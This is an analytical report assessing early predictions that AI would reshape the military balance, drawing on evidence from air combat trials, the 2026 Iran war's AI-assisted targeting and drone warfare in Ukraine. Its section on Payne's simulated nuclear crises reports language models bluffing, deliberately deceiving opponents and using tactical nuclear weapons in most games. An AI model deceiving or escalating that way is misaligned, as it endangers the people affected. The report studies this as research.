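# Early predictions (2016–2019) that AI would rapidly reshape the military balance, and how they have held up

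## What was predicted, by whom and how soon

Between 2016 and 2019, a small group of strategists and policy analysts predicted that artificial intelligence (AI) would fairly soon shift the military balance, meaning the relative fighting power of states. A new technology shifts the balance only when some states gain more from it than others. If it made every army twice as effective, the balance would stay the same, even though wars might look very different.

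Kareem Ayoub and Kenneth Payne were among the first to make such a prediction, in "Strategy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence", published online in November 2015 and in print in 2016. Ayoub was researching AI at Oxford alongside a medical degree, and Payne, a political psychologist, taught defence studies at King's College London. They argued that AI would have a profound effect on the conduct of strategy "in the very near future" and would disrupt existing power balances. They mostly meant narrow AI, which is built for one kind of task and which they also called modular AI. They treated general AI, with the range and flexibility of human thought, as a more distant prospect. Most of the evidence cited in their notes came from laboratories: a program that had learned to play video games, a model helicopter that could fly upside down, and a poker program that had solved a two-player version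 of Texas hold 'em. They also cited a US Navy demonstration of robot boats.

Events soon brought the subject a larger audience. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of Go, a board game with too many possible positions for a computer to search them all. The Pentagon was then promoting AI as the core of a "Third Offset" strategy. An offset, Payne explained in *Artificial Intelligence: A Revolution in Strategic Affairs?* (2018), is a way to compensate for a disadvantage in conventional weapons. In retrospect, nuclear weapons counted as the first American offset against the Soviet Union, and the information technologies of the 1970s as the second. In July 2017 the Chinese government released a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, which the Congressional Research Service described in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018).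 Less than two months later Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, a remark later quoted by many, including the Washington think tank CNAS (2018).

### What the forecasters committed themselves to

Greg Allen and Taniel Chan wrote the most widely known policy report of the period, the Belfer Center's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), for Jason Matheny, then director of IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency. They argued that future progress in AI would matter at least as much to national security as nuclear weapons, aircraft, computers and biotechnology had. They compared AI with these four technologies, drew lessons from how governments had handled each, and made eleven recommendations.

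Allen and Chan's comparison with earlier technologies was mostly a forecast of how far AI would change the strategy, organisation, priorities and budgets of the US national security community, because that was how they had measured the effects of those technologies. AI could change all of these without changing any country's military rank. They were more careful about the military balance itself. They expected AI to create new capabilities and to make existing ones affordable for more actors. Long-range delivery drones, for example, might give weak states and armed groups a kind of precision strike. They thought population size would matter less and that small countries with a real edge in AI would "punch far above their weight". But they also wrote that the relative balance "may or may not" shift away from leading states, and that their ten military scenarios were "not meant as firm predictions".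 The executive summary leaves out both caveats and describes the implications of AI as "revolutionary, not merely different", which makes the forecast seem firmer than it was.

By 2018 Payne was bolder on this point. The first of his claims about strategy was that "AI will change power balances". He argued that small advantages in the speed and accuracy of decisions can turn into dominance on the battlefield, so he expected the side with even a slightly better algorithm to defeat its rivals comprehensively. He thought the technical barriers to entry would favour advanced industrial societies, naming the United States, Europe and perhaps China. If AI overtook older kinds of military power quickly, the world might go from several great powers to one "with unprecedented speed". He also expected AI to tilt the offence-defence balance towards attack, making it easier to attack relative to defending.

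Payne also hedged his prediction, calling the AI of the day "narrow and brittle" and saying that militaries had so far made limited use of it. He expected the first military systems to be specialised ones working at the tactical level. He predicted significant effects on existing military activities in the "short to medium term" and thought these would not require human-level machines. He later widened the argument in *I, Warbot* (2021), which, according to his profile on the website of RUSI, a London defence institute, looked at the battlefield of the near future and the prospects for creative artificial strategists.

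These forecasts are hard to score for two reasons. Their phrases about timing have no years attached, although a decade is surely long enough to cover "the very near future". They also disagree about who would benefit. Payne expected power to concentrate in the states that were already technologically advanced, whereas Allen and Chan, in the Belfer report, saw at least a good chance that weaker actors would catch up. A shift towards the strong would confirm Payne's forecast and count against the Belfer report's, so scoring them means asking who gained as well as whether AI changed the balance.

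The Congressional Research Service found in April 2018 that only a small number of analysts expected AI to have minimal impact on combat, while a larger number expected its effect to be at least evolutionary and possibly revolutionary.

### Horowitz's alternative

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist then at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that AI is an enabler, more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a missile or a submarine. It can steer a vehicle, interpret information or help to run a battle. Recognising objects in holiday photographs is much the same task as recognising them in drone footage, which Project Maven, an early Pentagon AI programme, was set up to sort. On this view, AI has no single effect on the military balance to predict, just as the petrol engine had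 no single effect. Much of the engine's effect depended on the tanks, lorries and aircraft that people built around it, and on which armies worked out how to use them.

Horowitz argues that the outcome depends on adoption capacity, a military's ability to pay for a new technology and reorganise itself to use it. Ability to pay depends on the cost of each unit of hardware and on whether the underlying technology has commercial buyers or only military ones. Ability to reorganise depends on how far the technology disrupts what a military sees as its main task, and on whose status it threatens. For instance, fighter pilots run air forces and may not want pilotless aircraft.

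His main example is the aircraft carrier. The Royal Navy invented it in 1918, but it was the world's best navy at fighting with battleships, so it saw carriers mainly as a place to keep spotter planes for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, changed naval war by treating the carrier as a floating airfield that could strike on its own. The Soviet Union knew how carriers should be used, but it tried for decades to master carrier operations and failed.

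Horowitz uses the theory to ask three questions about any new technology. The first is how its use might change the character of war, which can depend on who has it. The machine gun helped attackers when only they had it, but helped produce the stalemate of the First World War once both sides did. The second is which organisations can put the technology to use. Every country in mid-nineteenth-century Europe had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move and concentrate armies quickly. The third is how fast the technology spreads, because the first adopter's lead lasts only if the spread is slow. Stealth aircraft spread slowly because they are expensive, complex and of no use to civilians, while railways spread quickly because merchants wanted them.

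In 2018 he could not say which of the two AI would resemble, so he considered both. If military uses of AI draw mainly on dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, then many countries can follow the leaders closely. The contest would resemble the late-nineteenth-century rivalry in steel and chemicals, and the gap between the strongest militaries and others would narrow. With quality roughly equal, states might again compete on numbers, or on who had better ideas about how to fight. In 1940 France and Britain had tanks, radios and aircraft, as Germany did, but Germany combined them more effectively.

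The outcome is different if the most important uses are exclusively military. Software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed has no obvious civilian counterpart, and even software borrowed from civilian use needs more protection against hacking and deception than a shop or a bank would require. Such systems would be hard to copy, so power might shift among the United States, China and Russia without evening out across countries generally. The cost of computing could have a similar effect, because training an advanced algorithm takes a lot of hardware, though running it takes much less.

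Horowitz took a clearer position in a later essay, *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, written during the coronavirus pandemic. He wrote that most military uses of AI would be adaptations of commercial ones, and that first-mover advantages in those areas should be limited. He expected specialised systems to be less common but thought they could matter more to the military balance.

This account is more persuasive than one in which better algorithms lead directly to greater power, mainly because it fits the historical cases so well. It is also harder to disprove, because it allows for power to level out, concentrate or barely change, depending on conditions. Horowitz noted that arguments about military culture can become circular, since it can be hard to tell whether an organisation is able to adopt a technology until it has tried. Still, the theory makes claims that later events can test.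 Capabilities built on commercial technology should spread quickly, and large shifts in relative power should be more likely where militaries have to reorganise to benefit. As a baseline, Horowitz judged that the use of AI in war in 2018 had not reached even the stage of the first tanks in the First World War.

### Four steps, and the first of them

A prediction that AI will shift the military balance can fail at any of four steps: the technology has to arrive, militaries have to adopt it, it has to change fighting, and relative power between states has to shift. Payne, writing in 2018, moves fairly quickly from the first step to the last, while Horowitz mostly emphasizes the steps in between. The first step, the general pace of the technology, is the easiest to settle.

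In 2017 Allen and Chan expected at least another decade of rapid progress in AI, and reported that most experts thought it would continue and even accelerate. They were right. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's estimate for GPT-2, a leading language model of February 2019, was about two seconds. In March 2025 the best models managed about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* analyzed several such measures and found a clear acceleration around the release of the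 first "reasoning" models in 2024.

These measures rely heavily on software and mathematics tasks, where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes weaker results on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This weakness matters in war because it may take years to learn whether a decision was good. Payne anticipated something similar when he wrote that strategic decisions would involve more ambiguity than tactical ones, both in the data and in what the machine should aim for.

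The expectation about general AI looks less secure. According to Allen and Chan, most researchers in 2017 thought it was several decades away. Horowitz cited surveys in which only half of AI researchers thought a machine would be able to write a best-selling book by 2049. It is too early to call the forecast wrong. But Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads a METR investigation of the AI company Anthropic as showing that AI has already roughly doubled the pace of progress there. If that acceleration compounds, she calculates, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. This is one researcher's extrapolation and it rests on a large assumption, though hardly anyone in 2017 would have thought the calculation worth doing.

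A further complication is that the texts of 2016–2019 were mostly about narrow AI. The leading models of 2026 are not narrow, since the same model can write software, analyse documents and plan a project. Horowitz explicitly set aside the case of a general algorithm that could write other algorithms and work in many domains. He wrote that it would give whoever had it first a substantial advantage, and that his conclusions about the spread of power might then not hold. Current models have some of those properties, but several companies have such models, whereas he was describing a breakthrough held by one actor.

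Machines that have to move through the physical world progressed more slowly. Allen and Chan cited carmakers' plans to have fully autonomous cars by 2021, a date the carmakers missed. Waymo, a sister company of Google, did eventually put driverless taxis into service in large numbers, and Fortune reported in November 2026 that they were giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the company's own count, they had 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). An independent study over about 50 million miles found a smaller difference, 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Even so, California barred the cars from its freeways that November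 after several drove into a construction closure, and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the country. Military vehicles would have to handle greater surprises than a closed lane, including some that an enemy had arranged to fool them.

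## The prediction that machines would make better military decisions

Payne argued that human commanders are slow to decide, and that passing decisions along a chain of command adds further delay. They also make predictable mistakes, including groupthink, confirmation bias, excessive optimism and poor judgement of risk. He argued that a machine would decide faster and without these faults, so it would tend to win individual fights, such as a duel between two aircraft. A military that won enough of them would gain a strategic advantage. Payne thought a machine could also provide this advantage more directly by advising leaders as a kind of "oracle", testing accepted wisdom against large datasets and finding an enemy's weak points. He was less confident about this advisory role, and expected considerable shortcomings to persist into the long term.

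In *Artificial Intelligence versus mission command* (2015), Payne argued that much of the speed would come from machines deciding on the spot instead of exchanging messages with a headquarters. Those messages delay action, lose some information on the way and give the enemy a link to attack.

In the same essay, Payne argued that commanders lose some control over how a machine carries out their intent. The British military practises mission command, which means telling subordinates what to achieve and leaving them to work out how. This depends on the subordinate's good judgement, and a machine may meet its instructions in a way that nobody expected. Commanders also can't write complete instructions in advance, because they often discover what they want, and how hard they are willing to fight for it, only once the fighting has started. A person could approve each decision, but that would give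 up much of the machine's speed. Payne thought this was fine in situations where it is better to lose a robot than to kill the wrong people, but a poor strategy against an enemy whose machines do not wait for approval.

### Why a small lead might be decisive

Payne claimed in a 2018 article that a slight lead in AI could be decisive enough to make the world unipolar, with a single great power. This makes some sense, because a side with a small edge in each encounter is almost certain to win most of them if there are enough independent encounters. A side with a 55 per cent chance of winning each one will win a majority of 101 encounters about 84 per cent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

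But real encounters are not independent, especially when the same software is used in all of them. A flaw that an enemy finds in one copy exists in every copy. The argument also depends on the quality of decisions being the main limit on a military, when the limit might be ammunition, fuel or numbers. Payne covered this with the phrase "other things being equal", which is a lot to assume in war. The lead also has to last until the war is over, and Horowitz's work on adoption gives reasons to doubt that it would. Finally, winning battles has to produce the political result that the state went to war for.

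Payne himself also pointed out that nobody would know for sure before a war whose AI was better, which he thought could encourage brinkmanship and miscalculation. I think this uncertainty also makes a sudden move to a unipolar world less likely, because a state cannot safely exploit a lead it is unsure it has.

### Tactician and strategist in *I, Warbot*

By the time of *I, Warbot* (2021), Payne distinguished more sharply between tactics and strategy. In an interview with the Carnegie Council that year, he praised AI's tactical ability but called the technology "a bit of a duffer" at strategy, though he allowed that this might change. Go is complex, but its rules are fixed and both players know what counts as winning. He thought flying a fighter was a similar problem. Strategy involves deciding what a society wants and what it would take to make an opponent back down.

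The second of these requires empathy, meaning the ability to work out what someone else is thinking. Payne's example was from the Cuban missile crisis, when General Curtis LeMay urged an invasion of Cuba. President Kennedy asked how Khrushchev would respond, and LeMay said Khrushchev would do nothing. Payne thought LeMay had failed at the first step of strategy, and he expected machines to struggle with it too. He thought algorithms might eventually run campaigns, for example by deciding when to commit reserves, but that people would still have a role in strategy for the rest of his lifetime. They would probably work with machines, much as some chess players consult a computer before they move.

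This was less of a reversal than it might appear. Payne had asked in *Strategy, creativity and artificial intelligence* (2016) whether machines would be good strategists, and answered "yes, but not yet, or any time soon". The 2018 article is more ambitious. Still, the later view changes the prediction, because a state with excellent AI and poor strategy may gain very little if machines win the fights but people choose which ones to have.

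In the Carnegie Council interview, Payne also expanded his list of likely winners. He expected small, technologically advanced countries such as Singapore, Israel and Australia to gain fighting power. He thought countries with large, manpower-intensive militaries would struggle to keep their relative position, and named Nigeria, Egypt, Iraq and, less certainly, Turkey.

### The tactical claim in air combat

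Air combat is a good test of the tactical claim because it is fast and the aim is usually clear. Payne's evidence in 2018 was a program called ALPHA, which Nicholas Ernest and colleagues described in 2016. In a simulator, ALPHA repeatedly shot down Gene Lee, a retired US Air Force colonel, who scored no kills. The program could run on a Raspberry Pi, a computer costing about $35. It used sets of rules that its designers had improved through a process modelled on natural selection, rather than deep learning, the technique that most of Payne's article was about.

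In August 2020, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran a contest called the AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams entered, and the winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. The conditions helped the program a lot. It received its opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft would not have. It also made head-on gun attacks that training rules forbid because they risk a collision. And the contest allowed only guns, while modern fighters mostly rely on missiles.

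DARPA and the US Air Force then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16. AI software first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 flew it in a dogfight against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within about 2,000 feet of each other. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A but did not have to take over. The Air Force and DARPA announced the test in 2024 but did not say who had won.

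Later tests moved closer to how air forces expect to fight. In May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab let software from the German company Helsing fly a Gripen E in long-range engagements, including one against another real Gripen. The software manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled to the pilot when to fire. In December 2025, Boeing's uncrewed MQ-28, working with crewed aircraft, used an air-to-air missile to destroy a target drone that was not shooting back.

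The technology went from a simulator to real fighters in about ten years, roughly as Payne expected. These tests are good evidence that software can fly a fighter competently in a fight. They are much weaker evidence that it beats good pilots outside a simulator, since the most relevant test has no published score, and they cannot show that one air force has gained on another.

### The strategic claim in simulated nuclear crises

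Payne later tested the strategic side himself. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) describes games in which large language models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each of the three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games were open-ended and twelve had a deadline.

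On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. These did not have to match, so the model could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, which counted as 1,000 on a hidden scale. Sometimes the simulation made a nuclear-level action more extreme than the model had intended, and only the affected side learned that this was an accident.

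Claude won eight of its twelve games against the other models, GPT-5.2 won six and Gemini won four. Deadlines strongly affected the results. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of its eight games with a deadline, in which it escalated much further. Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of its six with a deadline. Claude usually did what it had signalled when the stakes were low, but went beyond its signals once the crisis became serious.

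At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and simulated accidents pushed GPT-5.2 into it twice. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and attacks. No model ever made a concession, although eight of the available options were concessions.

These results count against the idea that machines decide without human biases. When the models underestimated an opponent, the average error was 135 to 179 points, depending on the model. GPT-5.2 tended to assume that its opponents reasoned as it did, and it mistook Claude's deliberate deception for incompetence. In one game with a 12-turn deadline, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and read GPT-5.2's restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. A University of Oxford notice for a 2025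 talk by Payne had already mentioned early findings of biases in machine decisions, some similar to human ones.

Several features of the study limit what the escalation shows. The rules rewarded escalation, because the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory. The instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. Payne acknowledged that 21 games were too few for robust statistical confidence in every finding, and that he could not fully separate the effect of deadlines from the rest of each scenario. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that all the games were in English. No people played the same games, so the results cannot show whether the models were better or worse strategists than human leaders would have been.

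I think the experiment changes about half of the view Payne held in 2021, though he does not say so directly. He thought then that machines were poor at reading other minds. In 2026 he found models reasoning about what their opponents believed, managing their own reputations and often predicting the next move fairly well, though some of their worst errors came when the stakes were highest. The experiment leaves the other half, about judgement of goals, largely untouched because the game set the goal. GPT-5.2 kept trying to avoid nuclear war while it was losing territory. That is bad strategy if the goal is territory, but many governments might prefer it to the alternative, and the score could not reflect that.

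### The wartime claim in Iran

The 2026 war between the United States, Israel and Iran is the largest test of faster decisions in combat covered in this report. The Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets, was at its centre. Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, wrote in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (November 2026) that Anthropic's Claude added a layer of reasoning within Maven.

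The war began on 28 February. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, including Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Brennan's Washington Institute analysis gives a total of more than 13,000 within 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led US forces in the region, said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said aircrews' threat intelligence now took two or three seconds to get, down from 20 or 30 minutes. Both commanders were describing their own operations, but their claims are specific, and the second describes a real tactical benefit unrelated to the number of targets.

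It is hard to say how much of the first day's total came from AI. Militaries usually prepare target lists before a planned attack, and at least one of the sites had been on file for years.

That site, in the city of Minab, was a girls' elementary school by 2026. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) gives 123 children. In July, Stewart and Ali reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) that lawmakers were demanding the Pentagon's investigation, but the Pentagon had not released it by late November.

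Press accounts of the investigation appeared in September. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, is the most detailed summary here and relays American reporting. US intelligence had identified the site as a military facility years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. Analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

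The IBTimes UK headline goes too far in saying that the Pentagon blamed the AI system. The same report also mentions old intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. The strike might have happened without Maven, since the error was in the records. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up such errors if it merely copies existing procedures. Maven seems to have given people a reason to think that something else was doing the checking.

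This is close to the drawback Payne saw in 2015, though it came about differently. He worried that machines would act before a commander could intervene. In Iran, people remained formally in charge, but Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that they had very little time to review each target.

Cooper said that US forces had met their military objectives in under forty days by degrading Iran's ability to threaten the region. The political results were much worse. In June, Turse (2026) argued in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* that the United States had achieved none of its stated goals. A few days later, in *Trump Celebrates Achieving Absolutely Nothing in Iran*, Turse (2026) described the terms for ending the war as a return to the status quo, with the Strait of Hormuz open and no nuclear deal. Those terms did not hold, and in August IBTimes'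 *'The Forever War'* (2026) described a conflict entering its sixth month. By late November, according to O'Connor, Khamenei's son led Iran, Iranian forces were still striking US forces in the region, and few tankers were risking the strait.

A more basic problem is that finding targets faster helps less once the obvious ones are gone and the enemy is still fighting. In July, Cooper reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted the list of targets.

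I think the war is fairly strong evidence that tactical wins don't simply add up to strategic success. It is weaker evidence about whether AI shifts the military balance, because the United States was far stronger than Iran before the war, with or without Maven, and it has failed to turn superior firepower into victory in several earlier wars where AI played no part.

### Goldfarb and Lindsay's objection

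In "Prediction and Judgment", published in *International Security* in 2022, the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay had made an argument that fits much of this evidence. They treat AI as a cheap way of making predictions, by which they mean using available data to fill in missing information. A decision also needs good data and judgement about which outcomes are worth having. When prediction becomes cheaper, data and judgement become more valuable, much as cheaper cars increase the demand for petrol. An enemy then has more reason to corrupt the data or create situations in which it is unclear what to do.

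They expect automation to work best where the data are good and the goal is clear. A simulated dogfight with perfect information meets both conditions. At Minab, the data were bad. In the wider war, the main difficulty was knowing which military actions, if any, would make Iran accept American terms, and a longer target list did not help with that.

The best reply is that machines may come to supply some of the data and judgement as well. Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote before large language models were widely used, and the models in Payne's games did things that look a lot like judgement, though unevenly. A machine could also check an old record against newer satellite images. After Minab, US Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*. The military balance is also relative, so if two states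 have equally confused goals, the one that finds targets faster may still have an advantage.

I find this reply more convincing about data than about judgement. Someone had already spotted the change at Minab, and better software might well have shown that information to the people choosing targets. It is much less clear how software could have improved the choice of war aims. Even the improvement in data depends on a military connecting its databases and keeping enough staff to question the output, so two states could buy the same system and get quite different results.

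## The prediction that cheap machines would replace soldiers and costly weapons

Allen and Chan's Belfer report described another way military power could shift, based more on low prices than on machine intelligence. They expected robot prices to fall steeply, as computer prices had. Autonomous machines would not each need an operator, so a military could field as many as it could afford and use large numbers of them to overwhelm expensive ships and aircraft. A country's power would then depend less on how many soldiers it could raise. Allen and Chan expected large, well-funded militaries to gain first, with weaker states and armed groups following as prices fell. Islamic State was already flying small remote-controlled drones when they wrote the report.

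Cheap drones can replace costly weapons even if people fly them. To replace soldiers, the drones must also be autonomous, because otherwise each one needs its own pilot.

### What an aircraft's price would buy

Allen and Chan assumed that a drone costs $1,000. They wrote that a military could buy a million drones for the price of one high-end aircraft, and that falling prices might bring the number closer to a billion. But an ordinary fighter costs about $100 million, which would buy only about 100,000 drones at $1,000 each.

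| Price of one drone | Drones for $100 million | Drones for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| $50 (after a 95 per cent fall) | 2 million | 20 million |
| $1 | 100 million | 1 billion |

At $1,000 each, a million drones would cost $1 billion, as much as an aircraft like the B-2 stealth bomber and more than most others. Even after the 95 per cent price fall that Allen and Chan considered, the same money would buy far fewer than a billion drones. For that, each drone would have to cost $1, which would not cover the price of its battery.

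The argument holds despite these errors, since 100,000 drones would be a serious problem for any air defence. More seriously, the comparison ignores what a drone can do. Most small attack drones fly a few tens of kilometres at best, so no number of them could do a fighter's job. They also need explosives, spare batteries and, for now, pilots.

Prices have fallen much less than Allen and Chan imagined. The standard attack drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers using video goggles and crashes into the target. It costs roughly $500. Motors, batteries and explosives don't get cheaper as quickly as computing does.

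Allen and Chan put the price of a 155mm artillery shell at about $150, so a $50 drone would have been cheaper. In October 2023 Admiral Rob Bauer, then NATO's most senior military officer, said the price of a shell had risen from 2,000 euros to 8,000 since Russia's full-scale invasion. Drones did become cheaper than shells, but mainly because shells cost far more than Allen and Chan had assumed. A shell, however, carries more explosive than a small drone and works in bad weather.

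### What drones have replaced in Ukraine

Ukraine is the best test of whether cheap machines can replace costly ones, because both sides use them in enormous numbers. President Zelensky put Ukraine's output at 10 million drones a year, with a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). *Pentagon Admits US Is Far Behind Ukraine in Drone Production* (Zakharchenko 2026) reported that FPV drones would account for 6 to 7 million of 2026's production. At $500 each, they would cost $3 billion to $3.5 billion, about the price of 30 to 35 fighter jets.

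The total is a politician's claim, but procurement figures are consistent with it. Powers (2026) reported in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* that deliveries through the ministry's procurement agency were almost 3.7 times those of the same period in 2025.

Drones now cause most of the casualties in Ukraine. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said they accounted for 95 per cent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Fedorov has long promoted drones, and not every strike causes a casualty. Estimates of their share of casualties in 2025 were lower, mostly around 70 to 80 per cent, which is still very high for a weapon that was hardly used in the first months of the invasion.

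Cheap drones have also destroyed some very expensive aircraft. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in lorries and launched them at bomber bases. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft, while US officials estimated that it hit about 20 and destroyed about 10. Even by the US estimate, the aircraft destroyed were worth far more than the drones, though the attack depended on a long secret operation as much as on cheap drones.

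Costly weapons remain in use. Ukraine still needs Patriot missiles to stop ballistic missiles, and Russia still drops heavy glide bombs from crewed aircraft. Drones now do much of what artillery and anti-tank missiles did, but both armies still use those weapons.

The evidence on soldiers is more mixed. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) described a Ukrainian front line increasingly held by machines. Russia is usually estimated to have about three times Ukraine's manpower, so Ukraine's survival partly supports the idea that population matters less. But Ukraine also had foreign money and weapons, and it turned to machines partly because it was running out of infantry. The machines also still depend on people, including drone crews, mechanics and supply drivers.

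Allen and Chan also reported a Russian plan for 30 per cent of the country's combat power to be remote-controlled or autonomous by 2030. "Combat power" has no agreed unit, so whether Russia has reached that level depends on what is counted. If drones carry out a share of Russian strikes close to the one Fedorov gave for the battlefield, Russia passed 30 per cent by that measure some time ago. By number of soldiers it is probably far short, since it still has hundreds of thousands of troops in Ukraine. Zelensky said captured documents showed that Russia planned to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions in 2027 (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*), but that figure does not show what share of its combat power these weapons would make up.

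Small flying drones piloted remotely by people did far more to make the target achievable than the machines Russia was showing off in the 2010s. One of those machines, an armed robot vehicle called the Uran-9, repeatedly lost contact with its operators when Russia tried it out in Syria in 2018.

### How much of this is AI

Kateryna Bondar of the Washington think tank CSIS found that Ukraine contracted for nearly 2 million drones in 2024, but only 10,000 of them, about half of one per cent, definitely used AI guidance (Breaking Defense, 2025). Most of the rest needed a pilot all the way to the target. Drones had therefore transformed the battlefield before AI guidance was common, and the change up to that point was mostly due to their low price.

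AI guidance spread because jamming can cut the radio link between pilot and drone, often in the last few hundred metres. With "last-mile targeting", the pilot selects an object on the screen and software steers the drone into it, even if the link fails. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* called this "fairly standard issue" on FPV drones. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale use of such software to 2025 on FPVs and 2026 on longer-range "middle-strike" drones. Nobody seems to have published a count for 2026 to compare with Bondar's.

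Drones can also avoid jamming without AI by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands without a radio signal. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that such drones rose from about a fifth to 70 per cent of those used by Ukraine's National Guard. The National Guard may not be typical of the whole army, but the figure suggests that even in late 2026 a large part of the force relied on human pilots and fibre-optic cables.

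AI does make each drone more useful. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company sells a guidance module for about $70, told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade's hit rate had risen from 20 to 80 per cent. If a drone costs $500, each hit costs $2,500 at a 20 per cent hit rate. With the module and an 80 per cent hit rate, this falls to about $710, and a crew gets four times as many hits from the same number of flights.

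These are a seller's preliminary results, and the gain depends heavily on the starting point. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served in a Ukrainian drone team in 2024 and 2025, wrote in *War on the Rocks* that 43 per cent of his team's sorties hit their target. At that starting rate, the cost of a hit would fall only from about $1,160 to $710. Forces News' *Ukraine winning AI drones race* also mentions a fourfold improvement for novice pilots, so the benefit may be largest for the least skilled pilots, which would matter to an army that has to train them quickly.

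None of this makes the drone an autonomous weapon, meaning one that selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each attack. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that AI handled individual tasks, such as navigation or tracking, but typically not the whole process of finding, choosing and attacking a target. A National Guard programmer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* called this "task-level autonomy". In September 2026, UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* reported that AI still could not fully replace the operator.

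Part of the difficulty is that a small drone cannot carry a powerful computer, and it needs autonomy most when it cannot connect to one elsewhere. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that most Ukrainian training footage came from cheap analogue cameras. Software trained on it could distinguish a tank from a person, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian.

There are some marginal exceptions. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones that could attack without a data link to an operator, though it did not establish that one had selected and killed a person autonomously. Ukrainian forces have used small swarms in combat. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that one unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, typically with three drones. After a person approved the attack, the drones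 coordinated the timing of their strikes. With the software, the unit needed three people for the job instead of nine.

This is the clearest evidence that AI can replace soldiers as well as shells, though it falls far short of the swarms of thousands imagined in 2017. Azhnyuk thinks full autonomy could multiply Ukraine's FPV forces by a hundred, but he could not predict when it would be deployed on a mass scale. Zelensky expects faster change and has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

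### Attack and defence

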